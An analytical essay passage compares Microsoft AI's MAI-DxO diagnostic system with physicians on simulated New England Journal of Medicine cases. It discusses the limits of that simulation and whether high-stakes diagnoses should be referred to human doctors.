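Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the company's system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist physicians on the same simulated patients. Each started with a short description, then asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The machine's lead was larger on the harder cases, the reverse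 of what Wu's division of labour assumes.

On these figures, the machine should refer few cases. With the costs used earlier, 100 for an error and 5 for a review, and a reviewer who is wrong 64% of the time, it should refer a case only when its confidence is below 31%. The machine failed on 17 of every 100 cases. If physicians solved those at their average rate, they would get about six right, but only if the system could identify which 17 to refer.

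The simulation differs from a hospital in several ways. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, built from 304 of the journal's cases. A language model held each patient's file and gave out a finding only when asked for it. If the real doctors had never ordered a test, the model made up a plausible result. Another model graded the final diagnosis.

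A patient in a written case never forgets a symptom, hides a drinking problem or looks much sicker than the test results suggest. Nobody has to examine an abdomen or notice that a frightened man's answers change when his wife leaves the room. Doctors wrote up the case after they knew the answer, so it is likely to contain the findings that matter, already in medical language. Every patient in the journal's series also has a condition worth publishing, whereas most people who come to an ordinary clinic with a headache have nothing serious, and much of a doctor's skill lies in leaving them alone. The emergency cases are probably closer to ordinary practice, and the gap was smaller there.

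The model may also have been trained on published cases, and the 2025 study kept its 56 newest cases apart to guard against this. Physicians in that study averaged 20% without being able to look anything up. The later physicians' score of 36% suggests that access to references matters, although the two tests may have differed in other ways. A real doctor can also consult a colleague or specialist. A hospital would refer a puzzling blood disorder to a haematologist, and the study did not measure how often a haematologist would be right.

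None of this fully explains a gap of 47 percentage points. A simulated patient lacks the same things for the machine as for the physician, and current language models handle some of them well, such as a patient's own account in ordinary words. It would be unwise for a diagnostic service to rely on generalists to catch the software's errors.

The result applies only to cases that are hard because the machine is unreliable on them. In medicine, such cases seem to be getting rarer fast, and there may already be fewer of them than cases on which a generalist is unreliable. The study doesn't address cases that are hard because values conflict. Once everyone agrees that an 88-year-old woman has a slow-growing tumour, someone still has to decide with her whether an operation is worth the months of recovery, and there is no answer key for that decision.

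Whether a high-stakes case should go to a person depends on the reason for sending it there. If the aim is to reduce mistakes, then on this evidence a serious diagnosis should go to the machine, or at least start there. If the aim is to have a person answer for the decision, the doctor should still sign it, but would need a better reason than experience to overrule the software on a hard diagnosis.
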